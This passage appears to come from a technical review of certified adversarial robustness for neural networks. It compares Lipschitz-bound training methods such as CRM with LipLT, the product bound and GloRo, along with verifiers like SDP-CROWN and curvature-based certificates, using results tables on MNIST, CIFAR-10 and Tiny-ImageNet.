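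The same mechanism may explain why the results depend so sharply on λ. Fazlyab and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with t = 5 and r₀ = 0.2. The table shows the percentages of test images that the network classified correctly, classified correctly under attack, and certified at 36/255:

| λ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.19 | 73.45 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 82.87 | 73.57 | 0.0 |
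| 15 | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 |
| 20 | 72.00 | 69.67 | 62.65 |
| 50 | 67.32 | 64.94 | 59.68 |

Between λ = 5 and λ = 15, certified accuracy rises from zero to its highest value, and ordinary accuracy falls by 8 percentage points. Accuracy under attack barely changes, so the main difference may be how much robustness the bound can prove. However, the attack figures are weak evidence. The attack used 100 steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 0.001. If that size is a Euclidean length, the attack could move an image at most 0.1 from its starting point, less than the permitted 0.141.

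Tiny-ImageNet has a similar threshold. At λ = 100 the network had 41.22 per cent accuracy and no certified accuracy. At λ = 130 its accuracy fell to 24.44 per cent and its certified accuracy rose to 17.8 per cent. On MNIST, by contrast, certified accuracy stayed between 61.98 and 62.40 per cent for λ = 20, 30 and 40. Each setting again used a single random seed, but the jumps on the other two datasets are much too large to be noise.

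A lower t makes the regularization stronger at the same λ. With λ = 20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 68.38, 72.00 and 74.03 per cent for t = 3, 5 and 7, and certified accuracy was 60.68, 62.65 and 63.07 per cent. This is expected, because reducing all the pairwise constants by 1 per cent raises R_soft by about 1 per cent of the weighted average of the ratios, and a lower t gives the larger ratios more weight, which increases that average. On MNIST, with the extreme setting t = 0.1 and λ = 1,500, all three accuracies were 11.35 per cent. This is the share of ones among the test digits, so the network probably predicted 1 for every image.

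The cut-off has a more gradual effect. On CIFAR-10, raising r₀ from 0.15 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 lowered accuracy from 75.66 to 74.82, 71.40 and 66.79 per cent. Certified accuracy at these four cut-offs was 63.47, 64.16, 63.46 and 60.99 per cent, peaking at 0.2, slightly above the perturbation size. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 59.33 per cent with a cut-off of 1.6, almost equal to the perturbation size, and 61.98 per cent with 2.2. Setting the cut-off somewhat above the perturbation size helps, probably because test images tend to have smaller radii than training images. Setting it too high lowers accuracy because the network is trained for larger radii than the test requires.

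Fazlyab and colleagues list having to choose these parameters by hand as a limitation. This is a problem in practice because a search that starts at low values of λ may show no certified accuracy until it crosses the threshold.

### Earlier losses with the product bound

Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) targets a fixed radius c instead of rewarding distance. It adds √2 · c · L to every score except the correct one, then computes the cross-entropy as usual. With scores 3, 1 and 0.5, where the first is correct, c = 0.1 and √2 · L = 10, the scores become 3, 2 and 1.5, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.46. Lowering the loss requires a larger margin or a smaller L.

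This method also needs to start with a small c, so Tsuzuku and colleagues increase it linearly to its target over the first five epochs. They apply the addition only to correctly classified images, as CRM does with its reward, and shrink it where necessary so that no rival's score rises above the correct class's score. With c = 0.5 in the example, the full addition would be 5, but the method adds only 2, which makes the strongest rival's score equal to the correct class's.

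GloRo leaves the scores unchanged and adds one extra score for the answer "not certified". If class j has the highest score and ε is the required radius, the extra score is

max_{i≠j} (z_i + (L_i + L_j) · ε),

or the same with the pairwise constant L_ij in place of the sum. If it exceeds z_j, the network gives no prediction. With the pairwise constants 4 and 10 from the first example, the extra score is 1.5 for ε = 0.1, so the network predicts the first class. For ε = 0.3 it is 3.5, and the network abstains, which agrees with the certified radius of 0.25.

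Training can then use ordinary cross-entropy with "not certified" as a class that is never correct. For ε = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.37. Leino and colleagues point out that Lipschitz-margin training raises every rival's score, even when that class's boundary is far away, whereas their extra score depends only on the most threatening rival. They obtained better results with a loss modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method. This loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the difference between the predicted probabilities with and without the extra class.

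All three losses use global constants, although a certificate for one image needs only a local one. Leino and colleagues prove that global constants can, in principle, certify any finite set of points that local constants can. If local constants certify the points at radius ε, any two with different labels are more than 2ε apart. We can then draw a boundary halfway between the nearest points with different labels, and use the distance to this boundary as the score, with opposite signs on its two sides. This function has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, and every point is more than ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them all. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce such a function, or that a computable bound will be tight enough to certify it.

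## Does a tighter bound prevent over-regularization?

Suppose the correct class scores 1 higher than the next-highest class, and we want to certify the image at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. The upper bound on the pairwise Lipschitz constant can then be at most 1/0.141, or about 7.1. The true constant can also be 7.1 if the bound is exact, but it has to fall to about 1.8 if the bound is four times too large. In that case, no perturbation shorter than 0.56 can change the prediction, although the certificate only covers perturbations up to 0.141.

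This unused robustness takes up some of the distance between the classes. If two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, the score difference between the classes changes by the sum of the two margins from one image to the other, so the pairwise constant is at least that sum. Each radius is a margin divided by the constant, so the two radii add up to at most 1, which is enough for 0.141 on each side. A bound that is four times too large divides both radii by four, so they add up to at most 0.25, and no network can have both images certified at 0.141. Larger margins don't help, because the constant has to grow with them.

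Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that a more accurate bound "prevents excessive regularization". This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on how the gap between the bound and the true Lipschitz constant changes as the weights change.

### Looseness that changes with the weights

If a bound were always too large by the same factor κ, using it would be equivalent to changing the training settings. The CRM loss rewards a larger lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and every ratio in this loss would shrink by a factor of κ. Substituting this into the formula for R_soft shows that training with the loose bound and settings t, λ and r₀ is the same as training with the exact bound and settings t/κ, λ/κ and κr₀. For κ = 4, the CIFAR-10 settings of 5, 15 and 0.2 become 1.25, 3.75 and 0.8. We could correct t and λ by multiplying both by four beforehand. But we could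 not lower the cut-off r₀ in the same way, because the final certificate uses the same loose bound and still requires a true radius of 0.56.

κ actually depends on the weights, so training can lower the bound either by making the network less steep or by moving to weights for which the bound is less loose. Two small ReLU networks from earlier sections show that the second option sometimes has no drawback but is not always possible.

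The layer with W = diag(2, 1) and G = diag(1, 2) has a product bound of 4 and a true constant of 2. With ReLU, we can divide the first unit's input weight by √2 and multiply its output weight by √2, and do the opposite for the second unit. Both matrices become √2 · I, the function stays the same, and the product bound falls to 2, which is exact and below the LipLT bound of 3 for the original weights. Gradient descent on a loss that contains the product bound can make this improvement without reducing accuracy.

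Rescaling cannot lower the product bound of 2 for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|. As we saw with orthogonal layers, no ReLU network with one hidden layer has a lower product bound for this function. LipLT gives the true constant of 1 because it accounts for the cancellation between the weight matrices. So a tighter bound prevents over-regularization only to the extent that a trained classifier needs such cancellations.

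### What the measured constants can tell us

On finished networks, the difference between the bounds is large. For networks trained with CRM, Fazlyab and colleagues report these average pairwise constants:

| Dataset | Weight layers | Product bound | LipLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 266.08 | 64.10 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.52 | 11.26 | 8.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 313.62 | 9.46 | 33 |

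Certifying an MNIST image at the usual radius of 1.58 requires a score difference of 420 when the pairwise constant is 266, and 101 when it is 64. At this radius, the MNIST network certifies barely one per cent of the test images with the product bound and most of them with LipLT.

However, the training loss for these networks contained the LipLT values, so it did not discourage weights with a large product bound as long as the products of neighbouring matrices stayed small. The table therefore shows how much weaker a certificate would be if we trained with LipLT and certified with the product bound, but not how loose the product bound would be if we had trained with it.

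Fazlyab and colleagues also tracked the average pairwise constants on CIFAR-10 during LipLT training, product-bound training, and ordinary training. With CRM, the constants grew during the warm-up. In the network trained against the product bound, the two bounds ended up very close, so the factor of 8.3 comes mostly from the weights that LipLT training finds.

Networks trained without a penalty show no such convergence in general. Khromov and Singh tracked the product bound and the largest sampled slope in fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional variant of MNIST. With 256 hidden units, the sampled slope grew by a factor of 63 during training and the product bound by a factor of 66, so their ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 units, the slope grew by a factor of 40 and the bound by a factor of 10, so the bound became relatively tighter even without a penalty. In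 ResNet50, the gap was about 40 orders of magnitude at the end of training, but the product bound was already around 10²⁷ at initialization. Much of the looseness in a deep network is therefore present before training starts, and an ordinary loss does not penalize it.

The two bounds nearly coincide under the product bound, which means that the largest effects of successive matrices add up almost completely and the network makes little use of the cancellations that LipLT could detect. Fazlyab and colleagues accordingly write that the product bound hinders the network's expressivity. Their comparison does not show how close either bound is to the true constant, and both could still be several times too large.

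### The ablation on CIFAR-10

The direct evidence comes from an ablation, in which Fazlyab and colleagues trained the same network with different versions of the method. They varied the bound (LipLT or the product bound) and compared pairwise constants with two of the cheaper substitutes. They also tried LipLT with the exact minimum R in place of R_soft. That version minimizes e^(−tR)/t, since this worked better with the exact minimum than the linear reward did. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent:

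| Constants | LipLT, R_soft | LipLT, exact minimum | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, L_ij | 74.82 / 64.16 | 78.28 / 62.62 | 62.29 / 54.68 |
| Per class, Lᵢ + Lⱼ | 64.74 / 56.47 | 77.38 / 59.27 | 58.47 / 50.33 |
| Whole network, √2 · L | 74.00 / 63.19 | 77.56 / 61.84 | 61.60 / 53.81 |

With pairwise constants, replacing LipLT by the product bound lowers ordinary accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and certified accuracy by 9.5 points. Compared with a network of the same architecture trained without CRM, which reaches 87.5 per cent ordinary accuracy, training with CRM lowers ordinary accuracy by about 13 points with LipLT and 25 with the product bound.

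The figures also fit over-regularization better than a failure to certify. The product-bound network has lower certified accuracy because it classifies fewer images correctly. Of the images classified correctly, 88 per cent have a certificate with the product bound and 86 per cent with LipLT. If the product bound only shortened the radii of an equally good classifier, its share would be the lower one. Fazlyab and colleagues do not specify which bound they used to certify the product-bound network, but the choice should matter little because the two bounds are nearly equal for it.

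### How far the ablation supports the claim

Each cell of the table comes from a single random seed. The gap of 9.5 points is probably too large to be due to chance, and it appears in all three rows. Differences within a column, such as the one point between pairwise and whole-network constants, are less certain.

The training settings are a bigger concern. Fazlyab and colleagues chose λ, t and r₀ by hand for LipLT and do not report choosing them again for the product bound, although a looser bound changes the effective value of all three, as the calculation with κ showed. Their sensitivity study eases this concern somewhat. Among the eleven CIFAR-10 settings that produced any certified accuracy with LipLT, ordinary accuracy ranged from 66.79 to 75.66 per cent and certified accuracy from 59.64 to 64.16. These settings included a λ more than three times too high and a cut-off two and a half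 times too high. All eleven did better on both measures than the product bound in the ablation. So errors of this size in the settings lower LipLT's accuracy less than switching to the product bound appears to, but the product bound may have a good setting that nobody tried.

GloRo's results suggest that this is the case, at least for ordinary accuracy. GloRo combines the product bound with the sum Lᵢ + Lⱼ. On the same architecture, it reached 77.0 per cent ordinary and 58.4 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 58.47 and 50.33 per cent in the corresponding cell of the ablation. The same kind of bound, with a different loss and GloRo's own settings, gave 18.5 points more ordinary accuracy and 8 points more certified accuracy. GloRo's ordinary accuracy is even higher than that of CRM with LipLT.

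The low accuracy in the product-bound column therefore comes largely from combining the product bound with the CRM loss and its settings. The certified-accuracy advantage of CRM with LipLT shrinks from 9.5 to 5.8 points when the comparison is with GloRo instead, and its ordinary accuracy is 2.2 points lower than GloRo's. Some of the remaining advantage may be due to the loss. A fair test would choose the settings separately for each bound, use the same loss for both, and repeat each run with several seeds.

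### A tighter substitute that trained worse

The ablation results seem to contradict the claim. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with pairwise constants, the average of Lᵢ + Lⱼ is 18.30 and √2 · L is 23.43, so the per-class sum is the tighter bound. Yet training with the sum gave 56.47 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 63.19 per cent for the whole-network constant. The per-class sum did worst in all three columns, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to be the cause.

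However, which substitute is tighter depends on the weights. For example, if the last layer has orthonormal rows and acts directly on the input, the scores are equally steep in perpendicular directions. L and every Lᵢ are then 1, and the true pairwise constant is √2, so √2 · L is exact, while the per-class sum Lᵢ + Lⱼ = 2 is 41 per cent too large. A penalty on L reduces the slope in the steepest direction until others are equally steep, which moves the network towards this case. The per-class sum cannot become exact there, however long the network trains.

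This explanation is a conjecture. Checking it would require the constants of the networks trained with each substitute, but Fazlyab and colleagues report them only for networks trained in the standard way. Still, the explanation shows that the ranking of bounds on one trained network need not predict their ranking in training, which depends on how small each bound can become on weights that still classify well.

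### The case for the product bound

Kuang and colleagues take this idea further and argue that the product bound needs no replacement. In their view, a suitable architecture removes much of the looseness, and training removes the rest. They write that "the trivial bound becomes tight when penalized" for networks with more parameters than they need. They use this to explain why the product bound also became tight during training in the original GloRo paper.

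Kuang and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns the rescaling of hidden units. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, without any penalty, until it reached 97 per cent accuracy. Its product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer form of the semidefinite program, gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. They then searched for the rescaling of the hidden units that minimizes the product bound, as in the diagonal example above. This took 31 seconds and lowered the product bound to 21.94 without changing the network's outputs. Rescaling alone therefore achieved 54 per cent of ECLipsE's improvement. They add that the remaining difference almost disappears for some other networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer.

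A theorem about linear networks shows the same for badly conditioned matrices. If several square matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their norms is 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimizing this product bound while keeping the function fixed therefore leads to matrices for which the bound is exact. For these networks, LipLT is exact without any change to the weights. A linear activation has α = β = 1, so the nonlinear remainder is zero and LipLT equals the norm of the matrix product.

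Kuang and colleagues also describe looseness that LipLT cannot remove. The function ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its product bound is a million. LipLT also gives a million, since the norm of a product of single numbers equals the product of their norms. In another example, 100 ReLU units receive x plus a bias, and the output adds them with alternating signs. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the slope reaches 50. In both cases, the product bound is 100 and LipLT gives 50. LipLT's bound is exact for the alternating biases but far too high for the equal ones. No bound that ignores the biases, including LipSDP, can be lower than 50.

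The quadrature layer, which replaces each unit with a cosine and a sine, addresses this problem. A shifted sine is a weighted sum of an unshifted sine and cosine, so the network needs no biases in its hidden layers. If two shifted waves cancel, their combined weights are zero, and so is the product bound. Kuang and colleagues also remove any term shared by all the scores. Their networks compute nine numbers and use a length-preserving matrix to map them to ten scores that always sum to zero. A shared term therefore can't add to the penalty on the whole network's constant.

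### Whether training removes the looseness for ReLU

The experiments of Kuang and colleagues include ordinary ReLU networks with the same penalty on the product bound, so we can separate the effect of the training method from that of the new activation. The sandwich network is a useful reference, because it can represent every feedforward network that LipSDP certifies at the imposed limit. The table shows the MNIST training loss of both penalized networks divided by the sandwich network's loss:

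| Imposed Lipschitz limit | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 21.5 | 8.5 | 0.91 |
| 35.9 | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| 59.9 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

At the strict limits, the product bound clearly hurts the ReLU networks. This effect disappears at a limit of about 60, where the constraint is weak. The ReLU network's loss there is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 15.5. Dividing this margin by √2 · 59.9 gives a certified radius of roughly 0.18, about a ninth of the usual 1.58 on MNIST. At a limit of 10, the same estimate for the sandwich network gives about 0.55. So for ReLU, the product bound stops hurting only at radii far below those Fazlyab and colleagues train for. Over this range, the results support the over-regularization argument for ReLU, even though the paper as a whole defends the product bound.

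In the autoencoder experiment, with a limit of 1, the penalized ReLU networks matched principal component analysis at the smallest size, but their errors were 4, 11, 14 and 40 per cent higher at the four larger sizes. The looseness of the bound may explain some of this gap, but not all of it. With large enough biases, every ReLU unit stays active on the bounded pixel data, and the network can compute the same linear projection as principal component analysis with a product bound of 1. Training did not reach this solution, so part of the gap comes from difficulty in training.

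These experiments do not settle the dispute with Fazlyab and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues do not compare against LipLT, their classifiers have hidden layers of only 100 units, and they measure training loss instead of certified accuracy. The experiments do show that the product bound can give good results when the architecture is one for which a tighter bound would improve them little. A tighter bound can still help ReLU networks under a strict limit.

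### The paradox of certified training

Another reason for caution is that, with a different kind of certificate, networks trained with looser bounds often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter ones. The looser bounds come from interval bound propagation, which Gowal and others made practical for training in 2018. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit over all permitted perturbations, and it is very imprecise because it ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic gives the range from −2 to 2. Methods that enclose each activation between two straight lines keep track of such dependencies and give much tighter limits.

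Jovanović and others (2022) named this the paradox of certified training and explained it by two other properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. Some tight methods are discontinuous because they choose the lower line for a ReLU unit according to its range. They use the line 0 if the negative part of the range is longer, and the line z if the positive part is longer. When the range changes from [−1, 0.99] to [−0.99, 1], the lowest point of the chosen line jumps from 0 to −0.99. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the bound that the gradient does not predict. Tight bounds can also be more sensitive, meaning that they depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which makes them harder to optimize. Lee and others (2021) had similarly found that the smoothness of the loss matters as well as the tightness of the bound.

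Later work supports the view that the difficulty lies in the optimization. Balauca and others (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps, and found that tighter methods could then outperform intervals. TAPS (Mao and others, 2023) combines interval bounds with adversarial attacks to approximate the worst-case loss more precisely. Fazlyab and colleagues cite it as a case where this added precision reduced over-regularization and raised both ordinary and certified accuracy. In a parallel to the near-coincidence described above, Mao and others found that training with intervals makes the interval bounds themselves tighter, but also regularizes the network strongly.

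The explanation by continuity does not apply to LipLT. For ReLU, the bound is an average of products of matrix norms, and each weight matrix appears in exactly one norm of each product. With the other matrices fixed, the bound is continuous and convex in each matrix, like the product bound, though it has kinks where singular values are tied. Doubling one weight matrix doubles both bounds, so LipLT is no more sensitive to a layer's scale than the product bound is. The ablation is consistent with this, since LipLT trained better than the product bound in every row.

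## Certified accuracy and other results

The ablation compares LipLT only with the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues also set CRM against other published methods. They name their own convolutional networks by their layers, so 6C2F has six convolutional and two fully connected layers. These are the main results from 2023, in per cent:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
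|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | CRM with LipLT | 4C3F | 96.27 | 63.37 |
| | Local bounds | 4C3F | 96.3 | 55.8 |
| | GloRo | 4C3F | 92.9 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CRM with LipLT | 6C2F | 74.82 | 64.16 |
| | AOL | Medium | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| | LipConvnet | 15 layers | 76.39 | 62.96 |
| | SLL | Small | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Local bounds with MaxMin | 8C2F | 36.9 | 23.4 |
| | GloRo | 8C2F | 35.5 | 22.4 |
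| | SLL | Small | 26.6 | 19.5 |
| | CRM with LipLT | 8C2F | 23.97 | 17.98 |

LipConvnet, by Singla and others, is a network of orthogonal convolutions. AOL, SLL and LipConvnet build the Lipschitz limit into their layers, while the other methods compute a bound during training.

On MNIST, CRM certified 7.6 percentage points more of the test images than the best earlier method in the comparison, with the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Under attack, the network still classified 88.04 per cent of the images correctly, but about a quarter of these had no certificate.

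The lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.36 points. With 10,000 test images, each percentage has a sampling error of about half a point, so CRM and the medium AOL network are practically tied. CRM used a much smaller network, 6C2F, which has only about 0.7 million parameters.

Fazlyab and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet result is 4.4 points below GloRo and 5.4 points below the best local method, though they call it "on par with the state-of-the-art". A tighter certificate for the same network could not have closed the gap with the local method, because the CRM network classified only 23.04 per cent of images correctly under attack, less than the 23.4 per cent that the local method certified. The training had constrained the network too much. One likely cause is the product rule that replaced LipLT for the last layer on this dataset.

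The comparison has other weaknesses. Fazlyab and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from the original papers, so the training procedures differ as well as the bounds. Where they could, they chose methods with networks of roughly similar size, and they included only the smaller versions of SLL and AOL, so the table doesn't rank the best results across all network sizes, even for 2023.

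### Larger networks with built-in limits

More recent claims to the highest certified accuracy come from networks with built-in limits on their Lipschitz constant. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that their network, BRONet, outperforms existing baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. Its layers use block reflectors, which are orthogonal matrices that reverse all vectors in a chosen subspace and leave perpendicular vectors unchanged.

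BRONet also has a new loss, with an annealing mechanism meant to increase the margin for most data points. CRM's cut-off r₀ has a related purpose, since it ends the reward for images that are already far from the boundary. A better loss or extra training data could also help a network with a penalized bound, so a record set by a new layer and a new loss together is weak evidence that the layer is better than a penalty.

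The evidence on scale is stronger. LipNeXt, which *Lipschitz Thinking* lists among the designs of 2026, extends Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as 6C2F. LipLT's calculation, which networks with built-in limits do not need, would be hard to use at that size. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and therefore 499,500 pairs of classes. For a plain network with 152 weight layers, LipLT would need 11,628 matrix norms at every training step. It would also have to pass 5,852 vectors through the middle layer together, more than ten times the 512 images in a CIFAR-10 training batch, so the running time would probably no longer grow only linearly with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues list the computation required for very deep networks and many classes as a limitation.

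Built-in limits thus have a clear advantage in scale and probably in certified accuracy too, though the second advantage is less certain because the evidence comes from comparing complete systems. Among the small networks of 2023, neither approach was consistently better. On Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo and the best local method both certified more images than SLL, although they computed a bound during training instead of building in a limit. A direct test would train networks of the same size on the same data, with the loss tuned separately for each approach.

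### Verifying the network afterwards

After training, a verifier can examine each image separately instead of using one Lipschitz bound for all images. Many verifiers use linear bound propagation, which combines the straight lines bounding each activation into a linear lower bound on the score difference. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works poorly for Euclidean perturbations. The usual lines are valid on a box, where each coordinate can change independently by up to ρ. A ball of radius ρ in n dimensions fits inside this box, but the box's corners are √n · ρ from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

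SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bound but recalculates its constant term for the ball. Consider one ReLU layer with output weights c and a ball around zero. We want the largest h for which

cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h

everywhere in the ball. The difference cᵢReLU(xᵢ) − gᵢxᵢ equals (cᵢ − gᵢ)|xᵢ| for positive xᵢ and gᵢ|xᵢ| for negative xᵢ. It is therefore at least |xᵢ| · aᵢ, where aᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. Adding the coordinates and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives h = −ρ‖a‖₂. On the box, every |xᵢ| can reach ρ at once, so the constant term has to be −ρ‖a‖₁, which can be √n times as large in absolute value. For balls around other points, Chiu and colleagues derive a formula from a semidefinite program, with one extra parameter per layer to optimize.

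One example is −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1. With both slopes equal to −½, the linear part can fall to −0.71. The box adds a constant term of −1, so the lower bound is −1.71. The ball adds only −0.71, so the lower bound is −1.41, which is the true minimum. The product bound also gives −1.41, because the function is zero at the centre and has a Lipschitz constant of √2. A Lipschitz bound therefore handles Euclidean distance correctly, even if it is crude in other ways.

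Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per dataset. They first retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, since certificates for ordinary networks would have been too weak to compare. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for some of these networks. The LipSDP column gives the tightest version that finished, and the last column gives accuracy under attack, which no valid certificate can exceed:

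| Network | Radius | Product bound | LipSDP | SDP-CROWN | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 29 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 33 | – | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 47.5 | – | 63.5 | 72.5 |

On ConvLarge, a network with about 65,000 hidden units and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than the product bound's. This closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the product bound's certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Ordinary bound propagation (α-CROWN) certified only 2.5 per cent, and two versions with additional search certified 5 and 6 per cent.

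LipSDP gained at most two points over the product bound. LipSDP is never looser than LipLT for the same function, so LipLT would probably have gained little on these networks either. This fits the earlier observation that training for a small product bound brings the different Lipschitz bounds close together. These results don't show how SDP-CROWN would compare with LipLT on a network trained with CRM, where LipLT is far below the product bound.

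Two verifiers certified more images than SDP-CROWN on the small fully connected MNIST network. GCP-CROWN, which uses cutting planes, certified 41 per cent, and a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53 per cent, almost the maximum. But GCP-CROWN took about 3 minutes per image and the full relaxation about 18, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. The full relaxation was too slow for any of the other networks.

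The extra accuracy of SDP-CROWN also takes much more computing time. On ConvLarge it took 73 seconds per image, so certifying 10,000 test images would take more than eight days on the same GPU. The product bound took 1.2 seconds in total, after which each image needs only a forward pass. It also gives a certified radius for every image, whereas the verifier checks one chosen radius at a time. The two methods work well together. Training with a Lipschitz bound makes a network robust enough to certify, and a slower verifier can then check the images for which the Lipschitz certificate is too weak.

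### Bounding the curvature as well

A global Lipschitz constant must cover the network's steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is much flatter near the image. Entesari and colleagues therefore use the slope at the image and a bound on how quickly the slope can change, which they call the curvature constant. This is the Lipschitz constant of the network's Jacobian, and it is finite for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. ReLU networks generally have no finite curvature constant because their slope jumps.

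Let m be the margin over one rival class, s the length of the gradient of the score difference at the image, and C its curvature constant. A perturbation of length ε can reduce the score difference by at most sε + ½Cε². Setting this equal to m gives the certified radius

(√(s² + 2Cm) − s) / C,

and the smallest value over all rivals applies. For a margin of 1, a slope of 2 at the image and C = 5, the radius is 0.35. If the global Lipschitz bound is 10, the Lipschitz certificate gives only 0.1. But with C = 200, the curvature certificate falls to 0.09, so it is better only if the curvature is small enough, in this example below 160.

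LipLT helps to compute C. If g is the first part of the network and f is the next layer, the curvature constants obey

C_{f∘g} ≤ L_f · C_g + C_f · L_g².

The first term accounts for changes in the slope of g, which f can amplify, and the second accounts for changes in the slope of f. L_g is squared in the second term because it limits how far the input of f moves and because the slope of g multiplies the slope of f. If the bound on L_g is four times too large, the second term is sixteen times too large, so a tight Lipschitz bound matters even more here than in an ordinary certificate. Entesari and colleagues compute L_g with the LipLT recursion that follows the layer outputs.

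They train by adding the curvature bound to the loss, and they adjust its weight to keep the training accuracy near 60 per cent. These are their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| 6C2F | Curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| Six fully connected layers | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
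| Six fully connected layers | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| Small SLL-type network | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Small SLL-type network | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

The curvature penalty is clearly better than CRM in this experiment, but the figures are not comparable with those from 2023. CRM reached 64.16 per cent on a 6C2F network in 2023 and only 36.25 per cent here. Even without robust training, the 6C2F network reached only 79.95 per cent ordinary accuracy here, compared with 87.5 per cent in 2023, so the training conditions must have differed. The need for smooth activations may be part of the reason. The SLL rows are more useful for comparison. They show that a penalty can improve a network with a built-in limit, especially at larger radii, although it lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 points.

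The same curvature constant can also be used to prove that an attack exists. A perturbation of length ε along the gradient reduces the score difference by at least sε − ½Cε². With s = 2, C = 5 and a margin of 0.2, some perturbation slightly longer than 0.117 must change the prediction, and the certificate shows that none shorter than 0.090 can. On one CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16 per cent of the images at 36/255 and proved that attacks exist for another 6.45 per cent. They conclude that the true robust accuracy is between 47.16 and 49.74 per cent. Their ordinary attack left 48.46 per cent of the images correctly classified, which lowers the upper bound to that figure.

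Entesari and colleagues also propose a tighter constant for certificates, the anchored Lipschitz constant, which is the largest slope between a fixed point and any other point. This is enough for a certificate, which only compares one image with other inputs and never compares those inputs with each other. For tanh at x = 2, the anchored constant is about 0.58, while the global constant is 1. Unlike a local bound, the anchored constant holds for perturbations of every size. In their MNIST experiments, anchored bounds were considerably lower than global ones. The idea could be combined with LipLT, but each image would then need its own calculation.

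### Neural networks in feedback loops

Lipschitz bounds also help prove that a system with a neural controller behaves predictably. Wang and colleagues study this using the incremental gain, which limits how much two runs of the system can differ when their disturbances differ. It is in effect the Lipschitz constant of the whole feedback system, where the inputs are signals over time.

The simplest proof uses the small-gain theorem and needs only the network's Lipschitz bound, so it ignores which directions the network amplifies and whether the rest of the system responds to them. Wang and colleagues keep some of this information. They use a fast Lipschitz method to get multipliers for all layers except the last, and a recursion to condense these layers into a few matrices. A small semidefinite program then combines these matrices with the last layer and the rest of the system. If the proof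 fails, the method reweights the input directions and tries again, for at most ten rounds.

Their most concrete example is a simulated spacecraft docking problem. A network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units adds a correction to a standard linear controller, and the thrusters may be up to 5 per cent stronger or weaker than intended. The incremental gain bounds how strongly disturbances in thrust affect the relative position and velocity. The full semidefinite program gives a bound of 1.15. The faster methods give:

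| Lipschitz method | Small-gain theorem | Method of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-SN | 2.10 | 1.48 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 2.01 | 1.45 |
| ECLipsE | 1.96 | 1.38 |
| EP-LipSDP | 1.79 | 1.23 |

A tighter Lipschitz method lowers the bound in both columns, but retaining the directions helps more. Even with the loosest Lipschitz method, the new approach gives 1.48, which is better than the small-gain theorem with the tightest method. Wang and colleagues did not test LipLT. Since LipLT reduces the network to a single number, it could replace the Lipschitz bound in the small-gain theorem, but it doesn't directly supply the multipliers their own method needs.

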